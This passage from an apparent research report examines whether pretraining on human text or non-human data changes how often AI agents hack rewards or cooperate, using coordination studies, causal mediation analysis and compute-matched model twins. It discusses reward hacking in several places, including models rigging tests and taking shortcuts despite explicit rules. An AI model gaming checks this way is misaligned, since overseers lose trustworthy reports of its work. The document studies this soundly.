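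The setting can matter more than the choice of model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which described cooperating as giving points to a partner. In Affonso's repeated games, which labeled the options with neutral letters and listed the payoffs, the same model cooperated 8% of the time. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate in a trust game was 10% with no history, 54% with one past round, and 10% with 80 past rounds. An agent pretrained on star measurements would understand descriptions of these games less well than one pretrained on text, whose training data probably discusses the prisoner's dilemma many times.

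### Cooks trained with and without human data

The social dilemma studies compare agents that all learned from human text. Research on coordination comes closer to comparing agents with different pretraining data, because it includes agents that had never encountered human behaviour.

Much of this work uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

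An early study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others with a simulated human, a network that had learned to copy recorded human games. Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but much worse with a simulated human. Sixty people then played with the agents in five kitchen layouts. Agents trained with the simulated human did better than the others in three layouts and about as well as the best of the others in two.

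The self-play agents failed in ways that could easily look like selfishness. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to move in one direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots and stood waiting for its soup while their human partners filled the other. Because the reward was shared, these failures lowered the agent's reward as much as the person's.

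Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play can produce superhuman players in competitive games but poor partners in cooperative ones. An opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the player, but a partner's unexpected move spoils a shared plan.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these saved partners, which differed in habits and skill. In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup than an agent trained with a human model, and people preferred the new agent. Removing the half-trained and untrained partners, which reduced the variety in skill, cut deliveries with a simulated human from 10.6 to 4.7.

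Human data may still help in harder settings. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human data was highly effective when the partners were real people, contrary to earlier results, and especially in a more complex kitchen.

Later work suggests that a narrow range of experience explains much of the original failure. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately. In one kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. The researchers then trained another set by self-play, but started the practice games from situations that came up when different agents were paired. These agents scored 184 with their own copies and 140 with one another. Most of the shortfall came from unfamiliar situations, and relatively little from incompatible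 strategies.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, but it worked better with people than agents trained with many partners in a single kitchen did.

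In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues then varied both the partners and the kitchens. With 73 human players, their agent scored higher than five rival agents in two kitchens it had not trained in. They did not compare it with Liang and colleagues' human-data agent, so it remains unclear whether enough variety can fully replace human data. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good coordination with 40 people after training with a range of suboptimal partners.

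### Diplomacy learned from scratch

Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe, mixes coordination with competition. Seven players give orders to their armies at the same time, and allies have to make their orders fit together. For example, one army can support another's attack, but only if its order names the move that the other army makes. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to anticipate one another's orders.

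Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there are no allies to coordinate with, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games.

The researchers then tested a separately trained DORA in the seven-player game against SearchBot, an agent built on records of human games. Equally good players would average 14.3% each. One DORA playing with six SearchBots scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1%. Each agent scored below average when outnumbered by the other, so which is more capable depends on who else is playing.

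These results do not show that human and non-human agents have incompatible values. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only 3% to 8% in a game with six copies of the other. Both had learned by the same method, without seeing any human play, but they had apparently settled into incompatible conventions.

Starting from human play helped an agent fit in with human-like players. An agent whose networks were trained on human games and then improved by self-play scored 36.3% with six SearchBots but only 3.2% with six DORAs. These opponents were all programs, although *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that agents trained by self-play from scratch also do poorly with people or human-like agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi. A Diplomacy score also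 doesn't show whether an agent failed to find allies or was outplayed by its enemies.

### Skill that depends on the partner

An agent's score in a shared task depends on its partners as well as on the agent itself. DORA would look strong when tested with copies of itself and mediocre when tested with human-like players, which makes it harder to choose a score for matching agents. Pretraining on human text may give an agent an advantage specific to human partners, which a general measure of capability would miss.

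An agent pretrained on star measurements could do badly with people because it doesn't know their habits. To check, researchers could first give it tasks with a shared reward, pairing it with copies of itself, with separately trained agents of its own kind and with people. If it does well with its copies and badly with everyone else, it has probably learned narrow conventions. Researchers could also let it practise with people. If unfamiliarity is the problem, cooperation should improve with practice, whereas a selfish agent may only get better at exploiting its partners.

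Both kinds of agent should also practise with an equally wide range of partners during post-training. Strouse and colleagues turned poor partners into good ones without adding any human data, so we would learn little about the effect of pretraining data from a star-trained agent that had practised only with itself.

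## Total effect, direct effect and what it means to hold capability fixed

Skill affects how often an agent hacks or cooperates, so researchers can compare agents of equal skill to remove that influence. Doing so also removes part of the effect of human text, because training on that text helps make agents skilled. Whether researchers should hold skill fixed depends on the question they want to answer.

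### Two routes from data to behaviour

A simple causal diagram has three boxes, labelled data, capability and behaviour. One arrow runs from data to capability, because an agent learns to program, plan and argue from human text. Another runs from capability to behaviour, because a skilled agent finds hacks more easily and needs them less. A third runs directly from data to behaviour and represents every effect the data has on behaviour without changing capability. If the human-imitation hypothesis is right, this includes making the agent's disposition more restrained.

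Capability is a mediator, because the data affects capability and capability affects behaviour. A confounder instead influences both the data and the behaviour. Suppose that rich laboratories were more likely to use human text and also spent more on training their agents not to cheat. Wealth would be a confounder, and part of the text's apparent effect would come from the extra training. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, call a common cause like this a good control, because holding it fixed removes a bias. They call a mediator a bad control for estimating the total effect, because holding it fixed blocks part of that effect.

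So it would be a mistake to treat capability like laboratory wealth and equalise it as a matter of course.

### Two effects and the questions they answer

Let Y(human) be the hacking rate an agent would have after pretraining on human text, and Y(non-human) the rate it would have after pretraining on non-human data. Let E stand for the average over many agents trained in the same way. Then

total effect = E[Y(human)] − E[Y(non-human)].

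Now suppose researchers could also set an agent's capability to some level c. Let Y(human, c) be the hacking rate of an agent with human-text pretraining and capability c. Then

direct effect at c = E[Y(human, c)] − E[Y(non-human, c)].

The statistical literature calls this the controlled direct effect. A negative number means that human text reduces hacking.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives several cases where the two effects differ. In one, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill could raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. A woman who wants to know whether she is more likely to get a clot on the pill needs the total effect. A biologist studying what the pill does to blood needs the direct effect, which doesn't depend on how likely the women in the study were to become pregnant. Another example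 is job discrimination. Race may affect applicants' qualifications, and qualifications affect hiring, but a court wants to know whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's race had been different and everything else had been the same.

Like the woman, a developer choosing between two sets of pretraining data on a fixed budget needs the total effect. If the agent trained on human text will hack less, it doesn't much matter to the developer whether restraint or skill is the reason. Someone testing whether imitation makes agents more restrained needs the direct effect, as the biologist does. So does anyone asking what will happen if better training methods make agents trained on non-human data as skilled as today's language models. The part of the total effect that came from the difference in skill would then disappear, while the direct effect might remain.

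The controlled direct effect gives "holding capability fixed" a strict meaning. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* describes it as the effect we would see if the mediator stayed at one level for the whole population, whichever treatment each member received. This requires setting the mediator's level, which is often impossible. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives the example of a drug trial, where doctors can't easily fix patients' blood glucose while they change the treatment. Researchers can't directly set an agent's capability either. They can train some agents for longer, or select agents that happen to score the same, but each of these may change other things as well.

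### Two invented agents

An invented example shows how the two effects fit together. Capability runs from 0 to 100, and an agent's hacking rate in percent is

hacking rate = 40 − 0.4 × capability + v,

where v is 0 for an agent pretrained on non-human data and −5 for one pretrained on human text. The number v stands for the disposition that researchers are looking for. When developers train both agents with the same amount of computation, the non-human-data agent reaches a capability of 40 and the human-text agent reaches 70.

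| Agent | Capability | Calculation | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human data | 40 | 40 − 16 + 0 | 24% |
| Human text | 70 | 40 − 28 − 5 | 7% |

The total effect is −17 points, the difference between hacking rates of 24% and 7%. The human-text agent has 30 more points of capability, each of which lowers its hacking rate by 0.4 points, so capability accounts for 12 of the 17 points. The other 5 are the direct effect. Because more than two-thirds of the difference comes from capability, comparing only the two hacking rates could exaggerate how much more restrained human text makes agents.

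In this example, the gap between the two kinds of agent is the same whatever level we hold capability at. At 40, they would hack 24% and 19% of the time, and at 70, 12% and 7%. The gap is 5 points in both cases because the formula adds the two influences. Pearl shows that this holds for linear systems in general, and that in other systems the gap can depend on the level.

The formula can't hold over the whole scale, because above a capability of 87.5 it gives the human-text agent a negative hacking rate. The 5-point advantage therefore has to shrink near the top of the scale, even if the agent's disposition stays the same.

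The downward slope is also an assumption. Hacking generally fell as models solved more of the problems set by Gabor and colleagues, but generally rose with capability on the impossible tasks built by Zhong and colleagues. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) adds some support for a downward slope, using science and mathematics questions that a model can answer by a shortcut without solving the problem. When models failed to solve a problem cleanly, the weaker ones took a shortcut more often. The correlation between accuracy and the rate of shortcuts in these cases was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect downward line. This may overstate the effect of skill, because a strong model gets stuck only on the hardest questions, whose answers may also be harder to guess.

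Even within *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the slope of hacking against capability depends on whether we count attempts or successes. Stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to end in an answer that the benchmark marked correct, so a count of successful hacks would fall less steeply with capability than a count of attempts, and might even rise.

If the slope were upward, with the formula 10 + 0.4 × capability + v and everything else unchanged, the non-human-data agent would hack 26% of the time and the human-text agent 33%. The total effect would be +7 points, with +12 through capability and −5 directly. The human-text agent would hack more, although it is exactly as restrained as before. As with the pill, the two effects have opposite signs, so researchers who looked only at the total effect would draw the wrong conclusion about disposition.

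### When restraint shows only in skilled agents

Restraint can affect hacking only if the agent has noticed that it could hack. In the earlier case with the downward slope, agents with a capability below 60 might score as hackers mainly by accident, for instance by setting off a faulty check without realising it. Restraint can't prevent such accidents, so v would then apply only from 60 upward.

The two agents still hack 24% and 7% of the time, so the total effect is still −17 points. But if we hold capability at 40, both kinds of agent hack 24% of the time, so the direct effect is zero. If we hold it at 70, the rates are 12% and 7%, so the direct effect is −5 points.

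Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect doesn't isolate the part due to capability, because the remainder depends on where we hold capability. The remainder is 17 points if we hold capability at 40 and 12 if we hold it at 70. The two figures differ because 5 of the points need both the text and the skill, so those points don't belong to either one alone. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states more generally that when the treatment and the mediator interact, the direct effect varies with the level of the mediator, and what remains after subtracting it no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation.

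Pearl describes a similar case, in which a drug causes headaches and works only when taken with aspirin. The patient takes aspirin only while on the drug, to treat the headaches. The drug does nothing if doctors keep the patient off aspirin, as before treatment, but it works if they hold aspirin at a normal dose. Pearl calls the first result the natural direct effect, since it keeps the mediator, aspirin, at the level it would have had without the treatment, and the second a controlled direct effect. For our two agents, the natural direct effect is zero, because it keeps capability at 40, the level that non-human data produces. A researcher who reported only that number would conclude that human text gives agents no restraint, when it gives restraint to any agent skilled enough to use it.

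The threshold at 60 is artificial, but the direct effect would vary with capability even without one. In the earlier model, the hacking rate is n × f × d, where d is the chance that an agent uses a hack once it has found one. Suppose d is 0.5 for agents pretrained on non-human data and 0.3 for those pretrained on human text, at every level of skill. The direct effect is then n × f × 0.2, which, with the earlier values of n and f, is 1.8 percentage points for weak agents, 6 for middling ones and 1.8 for strong ones. The difference in disposition is the same in all three cases, but it is easiest to see in middling agents, which often need a hack and can often find one.

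So a report of "the" direct effect is incomplete unless it also gives the level at which capability is held fixed. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, for example, compares the death rates of people infected in China and Italy and gets a separate direct effect for each age group. Pearl advises choosing the level to match the policy under consideration. For agents that people will actually use, a capability level of 70 is a better choice than 40, because nobody would give real work to an agent that hacks mostly by mistake. Reporting the direct effect at several levels would be better still, since a difference that grows with capability has different implications from one that shrinks.

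### When a third factor affects both skill and hacking

When researchers can't set capability directly, they often train many agents on each kind of pretraining data, test them, and compare those with similar scores. Selecting agents this way can introduce a bias that the original experiment did not have.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use an imaginary civics class to show how selecting on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment can change, can bias a comparison. A school assigns students to the class at random and later checks who voted. The researchers want to set aside the effect of political interest, so they compare only students whose interest was low after the class ended. But the class will have raised the interest of students who were open to persuasion, many of them from better-off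 families. Those who took the class and still have little interest are disproportionately poor and were unlikely to vote anyway. The untreated students with little interest include many better-off students who would have become interested if they had taken the class. The class may therefore seem to reduce voting even if it had no effect. By selecting on political interest, the researchers have undone their randomisation.

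Capability is also a post-treatment variable, and program code could have the same role as family background. Suppose half the agents of each kind, chosen at random, also train on a large amount of automatically generated code, which records no human behaviour. The extra code raises capability by 30 points. Agents also learn from it how tests work and how to fool them, which adds 8 points to the hacking rate at any given capability. The rest of the formula is unchanged, and v again applies at every level.

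| Main data | Extra code | Capability | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | No | 40 | 24% |
| Non-human | Yes | 70 | 20% |
| Human text | No | 70 | 7% |
| Human text | Yes | 100 | 3% |

The simple comparison still gives the correct total effect. The non-human-data agents average 22% and the human-text agents 5%, a difference of −17 points, as before. Among agents with a capability of 70, the hacking rates are 20% and 7%, a difference of 13 points, although the true direct effect is only 5. The other 8 points come from the extra code, because non-human-data agents reached 70 only with it, while the human-text agents at 70 had none. If code had lowered hacking by 8 points instead, the rates at 70 would have been 4% and 7%, and the human-text agents would have looked less restrained than the others.

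An experiment by Montgomery and colleagues shows how large such errors can be. They showed about 1,200 people online a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court, which lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far people thought Eid's politics were from their own, the effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 among people who thought Eid's politics were close to theirs and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

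The selection caused the reversal. Trump's endorsement made Eid seem more conservative, so people who felt close to Eid after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading about it. The mistake is common. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 had selected on or controlled for something the treatment could have changed.

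*Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) recommends a method from biostatistics that can estimate the controlled direct effect without this bias under certain conditions. As *Estimating controlled direct effects* explains, the method estimates the mediator's effect on the outcome, removes that effect from the outcome, and then compares the treated with the untreated.

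For our agents, researchers would first find agents with the same main data and the same amount of code that differ in capability for some other reason, such as longer training. Comparing these agents would show that each point of capability lowers the hacking rate by 0.4 points. Adding 0.4 × capability back to each rate in the table gives 40 and 48 for the non-human-data agents and 35 and 43 for the human-text agents. The averages are 44 and 39, which gives the correct difference of 5 points.

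The method succeeds here because the researchers know about the code and have measured it. If they ignore it, they will misjudge the effect of capability in the first step and get 13 points again. Agents' data can differ in many other ways that affect both skill and hacking, such as how much of it describes games, security flaws or exams. Montgomery and colleagues warn that most methods for separating direct from indirect effects assume that researchers have measured every such factor. They add that finding no difference in the mediator between the two groups does not rule out the bias. Two groups of agents with the same average capability score could therefore still differ in how they became capable, even if the scores contained no noise.

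Studies disagree about how much program code itself raises capability. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, finds that code helps language models reason in ordinary language when it makes up about 15% to 25% of the pretraining data. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that code usually makes up 10% to 30% of the data but finds that pure code does not directly improve reasoning. It suggests that earlier studies may have credited code with benefits that came from documents mixing code, prose and mathematics. It also reports that adding mathematical data improved performance on competitive programming by up to 37% but reduced it on reasoning about code by up to 17%. The same change in data can therefore raise capability on one test and lower it on another, so agents with equal scores on the first can have unequal scores on the second.

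### Whether restraint is itself a skill learned from text

There is a deeper objection to the whole idea of a direct effect. It runs as follows.

1. An agent can hold back from cheating only if it can tell what counts as cheating.
2. Telling what counts as cheating is a capability. Researchers can test it with questions that have right and wrong answers, and agents can be better or worse at it.
3. Agents learn it from human text, which is full of people making rules, breaking them and blaming one another. Sensor readings contain nothing of the kind.
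4. Holding capability fixed means holding every capability fixed, including this one.

If all four premises are true, there may be nothing left to compare. An agent trained on non-human data that understood human norms as well as a language model does would already have acquired what was supposed to set the language model apart. Capability and disposition would be the same thing, so holding capability fixed would remove the effect of human text that we want to measure, just as holding your temperature constant would remove the warming effect of a coat.

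The first premise is a little too strong. An agent might leave the tests alone because the programmers it learned to imitate nearly always did, without any idea that editing them would be wrong. But that habit gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations, where the agent has to work out what people would object to.

Recognising cheating is almost certainly a capability, and some ordinary skills seem to depend on it. Zhao and colleagues attribute stronger models' better results partly to greater skill at inferring what a specification and its tests are meant to achieve. That skill is close to knowing what the user would count as cheating.

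Today's language models probably learn norms from human text, but text need not be the only source. Developers could teach some rules to an agent pretrained without human data by showing it permitted and forbidden actions during post-training. It would probably learn a narrower set of rules than an agent trained on human text, and be less able to extend them to new cases.

The fourth premise is the best one to challenge. Capability is a collection of abilities, and researchers can choose which ones to hold fixed. They could measure how well agents write programs, make plans and find exploits, but not how well agents recognise what people would call cheating. Any effect that pretraining data has on behaviour through norm knowledge would then count towards the direct effect, because it does not pass through measured capability. Courts face a similar choice in Pearl's discrimination cases, where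 "everything else the same" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which qualifications are relevant to the job.

This reply keeps the comparison usable but changes what it measures. Suppose that, of the 5 points in the invented example, 3 arise because the human-text agent knows that rigging tests is cheating, and the other 2 because it would be less willing to rig them even if both agents knew this. The direct effect is 5 points if the capability measure leaves out norm knowledge, but only 2 if it includes it. Only those 2 points reflect disposition in the strict sense of what an agent tends to do when it understands its options. The other 3 reflect a difference in knowledge, even though a rigged test does the same damage whether or not the agent knows that rigging it is cheating.

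If an agent hacks because it doesn't know the rule, a developer may only have to explain it, but explaining will do much less if the agent knows the rule and hacks anyway. The developer can't tell from a direct effect of 5 points which of these problems to expect.

It is also hard to build a capability measure that excludes norm knowledge. A test based on realistic programming jobs would also measure some of it, because doing such a job well includes working out what the customer meant. Researchers could instead use tasks with completely explicit rules, such as formal puzzles, which don't require guessing anyone's intentions. But puzzle scores may not predict well how often an agent gets stuck on real work, and so how often it needs a hack. The direct effect would then include part of the difference in skill, which would look like a difference in disposition.

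Some evidence suggests that an agent can know a norm without following it. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking in all five models they tested but did not end it. In their written reasoning, some models acknowledged the rules of the game and dismissed the legitimate ways to win before turning to a hack. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, stronger instructions against hacking led models to take fewer shortcuts and decline to answer more often. Since the models themselves were the same throughout, a change in underlying skill cannot explain the change in hacking.

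Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer more general evidence. They pushed six families of language models towards opposite ends of four propensities, including risk aversion and the readiness to answer questions the model knows nothing about. They used easy questions so that a lack of ability would not limit the results. The shifts changed the models' performance, and propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. They class norm compliance as a propensity, but none of the four they tested was restraint from cheating, so the results don't settle the matter for reward hacking.

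All of these models learned from human text and presumably understood the instructions they received. The results show that agents that know the norms can still differ in how far they act on them, but not that an agent without this knowledge could be restrained at all. A researcher comparing a human-text agent with a non-human-data agent should therefore decide in advance whether norm knowledge counts as capability, and test it separately in either case. If the non-human-data agent hacks more and fails the norm test, its behaviour may reflect ignorance of the norms. If it passes and still hacks more than an equally skilled human-text agent, a difference in disposition becomes the more likely explanation.

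## Compute-matched comparisons

The simplest way to compare agents with different pretraining data is to train each with the same amount of computation. Researchers choose one network design and size, train one copy on human text and another on non-human data, and stop both after the same number of arithmetic operations. They then give both copies the same post-training and count how often each hacks its reward or cooperates. Any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the data, either because it made one agent more skilled or because it changed the agents' dispositions directly.

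### Counting operations

Developers usually estimate the computation used in training as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, mainly its weights. Tokens are the pieces that developers cut the training data into, such as short words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the network takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four.

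The best worked case is talkie, a language model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on text published before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and its training covered 260 billion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

By this formula, two networks of the same size that use the same number of operations also process the same number of tokens. But one may process less unique text, because a developer who is short of data can repeat it. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had only 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They went through it about 2.6 times, so their 7.24-billion-parameter model processed about 140 billion tokens, using roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations. A web-trained model could use the same number of operations without repeating any page.

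Researchers can match the amount of data instead of compute. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models trained on equal numbers of words from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and from a mixture that includes dialogue and speech addressed to children. Counting words works for two collections of English, but not for a record of stellar brightness, which contains no words. Compute can still be matched in that case because it is measured in operations, which are the same for any kind of data.

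### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained a model on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. To evaluate it, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and number of training operations on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They also trained pairs of smaller models with less compute.

The twins performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge tests, partly because some questions concerned things that happened or became known after 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap, but talkie's average score across the standard tests remained lower than its twin's.

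The gap was much wider in programming. Levine and colleagues showed the models some example functions in Python, a language invented decades after 1930, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, whose data included code. The old-text models' correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

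Levine and colleagues suspect that talkie's lower scores come partly from its subject matter and partly from poor transcription. Every pre-1931 text began on paper, and the software that turned page images into text made many mistakes. To measure the effect of these mistakes, the team trained models on different transcriptions of the same texts. With the same compute, models trained on the raw machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. If that 70% can be applied directly to compute, talkie's 2 × 10²² operations achieved about as much as 1.4 × 10²² would have on human transcriptions.

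Equal compute did not produce equal capability, even though both datasets were human writing, mostly in the same language. The capability gap would presumably be much larger if one dataset contained no language.

Judging which twin is more capable is also harder than it looks. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested both on questions drawn from English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They scored a model as correct when it assigned a higher probability to the authentic answer than to the wrong ones.

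| Questions based on texts from 1831–1930 | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing phrases and sentences | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Matching a given subject, form and social setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Talkie won every category. Some of its lead comes from style, because a model trained on modern text may choose a wrong answer that sounds modern over a correct one that sounds Victorian.

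Luo and colleagues measured how much writing style alone can affect benchmark scores. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that required modern knowledge, then had a language model rewrite many of the rest in older prose. For example, baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while their 1913 model rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Talkie's score barely changed. The gap between GPT-2 XL and the 1913 model shrank from 12 points to about one, although the two versions of the test were meant to be equally difficult.

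If a change of prose style can do that, a test written in English would be a poor measure of what an agent pretrained on star measurements had learned. Researchers would first have to train the agent to understand the questions, and its score would then depend on how well that training worked.

### Comparing how the twins behave

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often talkie and its twin hack their rewards or cooperate. The project's Hugging Face account, talkie-lm, lists a chat version of talkie but only a base version of the twin, so anyone comparing them as agents would have to post-train at least one of them.

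Talkie's existing chat version is a poor starting point, because Levine and colleagues used modern AI models to make it. They began with questions and answers extracted from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar books. They then had talkie respond to a range of requests and trained it towards the responses that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

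Anthropic trained Claude on a great deal of modern human text and has trained it extensively to behave well. If talkie's chat version behaved considerately, we couldn't tell whether it had learned this from the writers of 1930 or from Claude. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from an AI judge inevitably gives talkie some modern habits. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in a web article.

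Giving the twin identical post-training would make the comparison fairer, but Claude would still influence both models towards the same behaviour, which could hide a real difference between them. The problem would be worse for an agent pretrained on non-human data, since conversations with Claude would teach it human habits that the experiment was designed to keep out.

Luo and colleagues were more careful about this with their 1913 model. Every answer in its post-training examples could use only words from a particular pre-1913 passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and a version of the 1913 model wrote the questions for nearly 288,000 more. A modern model still decided which examples were good enough to keep, but it had much less control over what the answers contained.

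The 1913 model has no counterpart trained the same way on modern data. Luo and colleagues compared it with GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, which differ from it in size and amount of training as well as in data. A modern counterpart trained with the same 6 × 10²¹ operations and post-trained by the same method would give a cleaner comparison than talkie's chat version could.

A corpus of old text can also contain later information. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations because the filter missed some later documents. Luo and colleagues traced two similar leaks to journals that libraries had dated by their first volume. They warn that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts. An experiment with non-human data would need similar checks, since a factory's sensor log may include operators' typed notes.

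The closest published study, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), examines how talkie affects people. It randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Talking with talkie made people less inclined to believe that their great-grandparents' generation had cared more about being good. Yakura and colleagues caution that the models also differ in style and capability, and that no available model differs from a historical one "in its cutoff alone". Because talkie handles long conversations less well, they used short predictions to keep that weakness from affecting the result. Researchers comparing the conduct of agents with unequal capabilities could likewise choose tasks that avoid the weaker agent's known limitations.

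### What equal compute means for non-human data

With non-human data, researchers have to decide what counts as a token. Suppose a telescope reports a star's brightness as a four-digit number. If a developer gives each possible reading its own token, 260 billion tokens will hold 260 billion readings. If the developer instead uses one token for each digit and one for the space after the number, the same number of tokens will hold only 52 billion readings. Both versions match talkie's compute exactly, but the first contains five times as many observations.

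A network can also learn more from some tokens than from others. Once it can predict a star of steady brightness, another billion readings of that star add almost nothing, whereas another billion words of varied prose will probably contain new facts and arguments. The developer could keep only the unusual stars, but then the result would depend on how well the data was selected.

The best network size may differ too. By the formula, many combinations of size and data use the same compute. Talkie's training used 20 tokens per parameter, close to a common rule of thumb for text. A network of 3.25 billion parameters trained on 1.04 trillion tokens would also use about 2 × 10²² operations, and it might suit simple, repetitive sensor data better.

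Giving both agents 13 billion parameters may handicap the one trained on sensor readings. Using the best size for each dataset avoids this, but the agents then differ in size as well as data, and Pan and colleagues found that changing a network's size can change how much it hacks. Researchers who want to know what data does to a particular network should therefore keep the size fixed and expect the answer to depend partly on the size they choose. Developers who want the best agent for the money should use the best size for each dataset.

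### Equal reinforcement learning

Post-training has its own budget, which can be equalised by giving both agents the same number of reinforcement learning steps on the same tasks. However, one agent may still get much more to learn from those steps than the other.

In one common reinforcement learning method, the agent tries each task several times and is trained to make its higher-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing from that task. Suppose an agent pretrained on human text succeeds in 30% of its attempts and one pretrained on star measurements succeeds in 1%. With eight attempts per task, the text-trained agent will succeed at least once, and so have something to learn from, on 94% of tasks (1 − 0.7⁸), but the star-trained agent on only 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). *mini-coder*, a project on small programming models, uses the share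 of problems a model solves at least once in several attempts as a sign of how suitable the model is for reinforcement learning.

The agents may also learn different kinds of behavior. Suppose the successes above are all honest, but each agent also earns the reward by hacking in 4% of its attempts. Hacks then make up about 12% of the text-trained agent's rewarded attempts (4 of every 34) and 80% of the star-trained agent's (4 of every 5). Although both agents began by hacking equally often, reinforcement learning mostly rewards the text-trained agent for doing the work and the star-trained agent for cheating, so they may well have different dispositions by the end of training.

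Skill can therefore affect both how often an agent needs a hack now and what it learned to prefer during training. Comparing the agents later, at equal skill, wouldn't remove the second effect, because the star-trained agent would have picked up the habit of using hacks while it was still weak.

It seems better to give both agents the same compute budget and report how many of each agent's attempts were rewarded, and how many of those were hacks. Training both agents until they had the same number of honest successes would make the compute unequal, because 300 successes would take the text-trained agent about 1,000 attempts and the star-trained agent about 30,000. The budget should count operations as well as steps, because an agent that writes longer answers uses more computation per step.

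Supervised fine-tuning may avoid some of this, because it shows both agents the same examples whether or not they could have produced them. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained talkie and a web-trained counterpart on the same 100,000 recorded attempts at repairing software. On 446 real software problems, talkie then solved 4.5% on average and the web-trained model 5.8%. That difference is small enough to be noise, but both models solved so few problems that the test could easily have missed a real difference in skill. Training on the same recordings may also make the agents' dispositions more alike. The recordings in *mini-coder* came from a larger modern model, and if those in *talkie-1930-coder* did too, both agents were learning that model's habits along with its methods.

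### When the total effect is the right answer

In the two-agent example, a compute-matched comparison would give hacking rates of 24% and 7%, recovering the total effect of −17 points. This works because the researchers assign the data themselves and don't select agents afterwards by their scores, which avoids the bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

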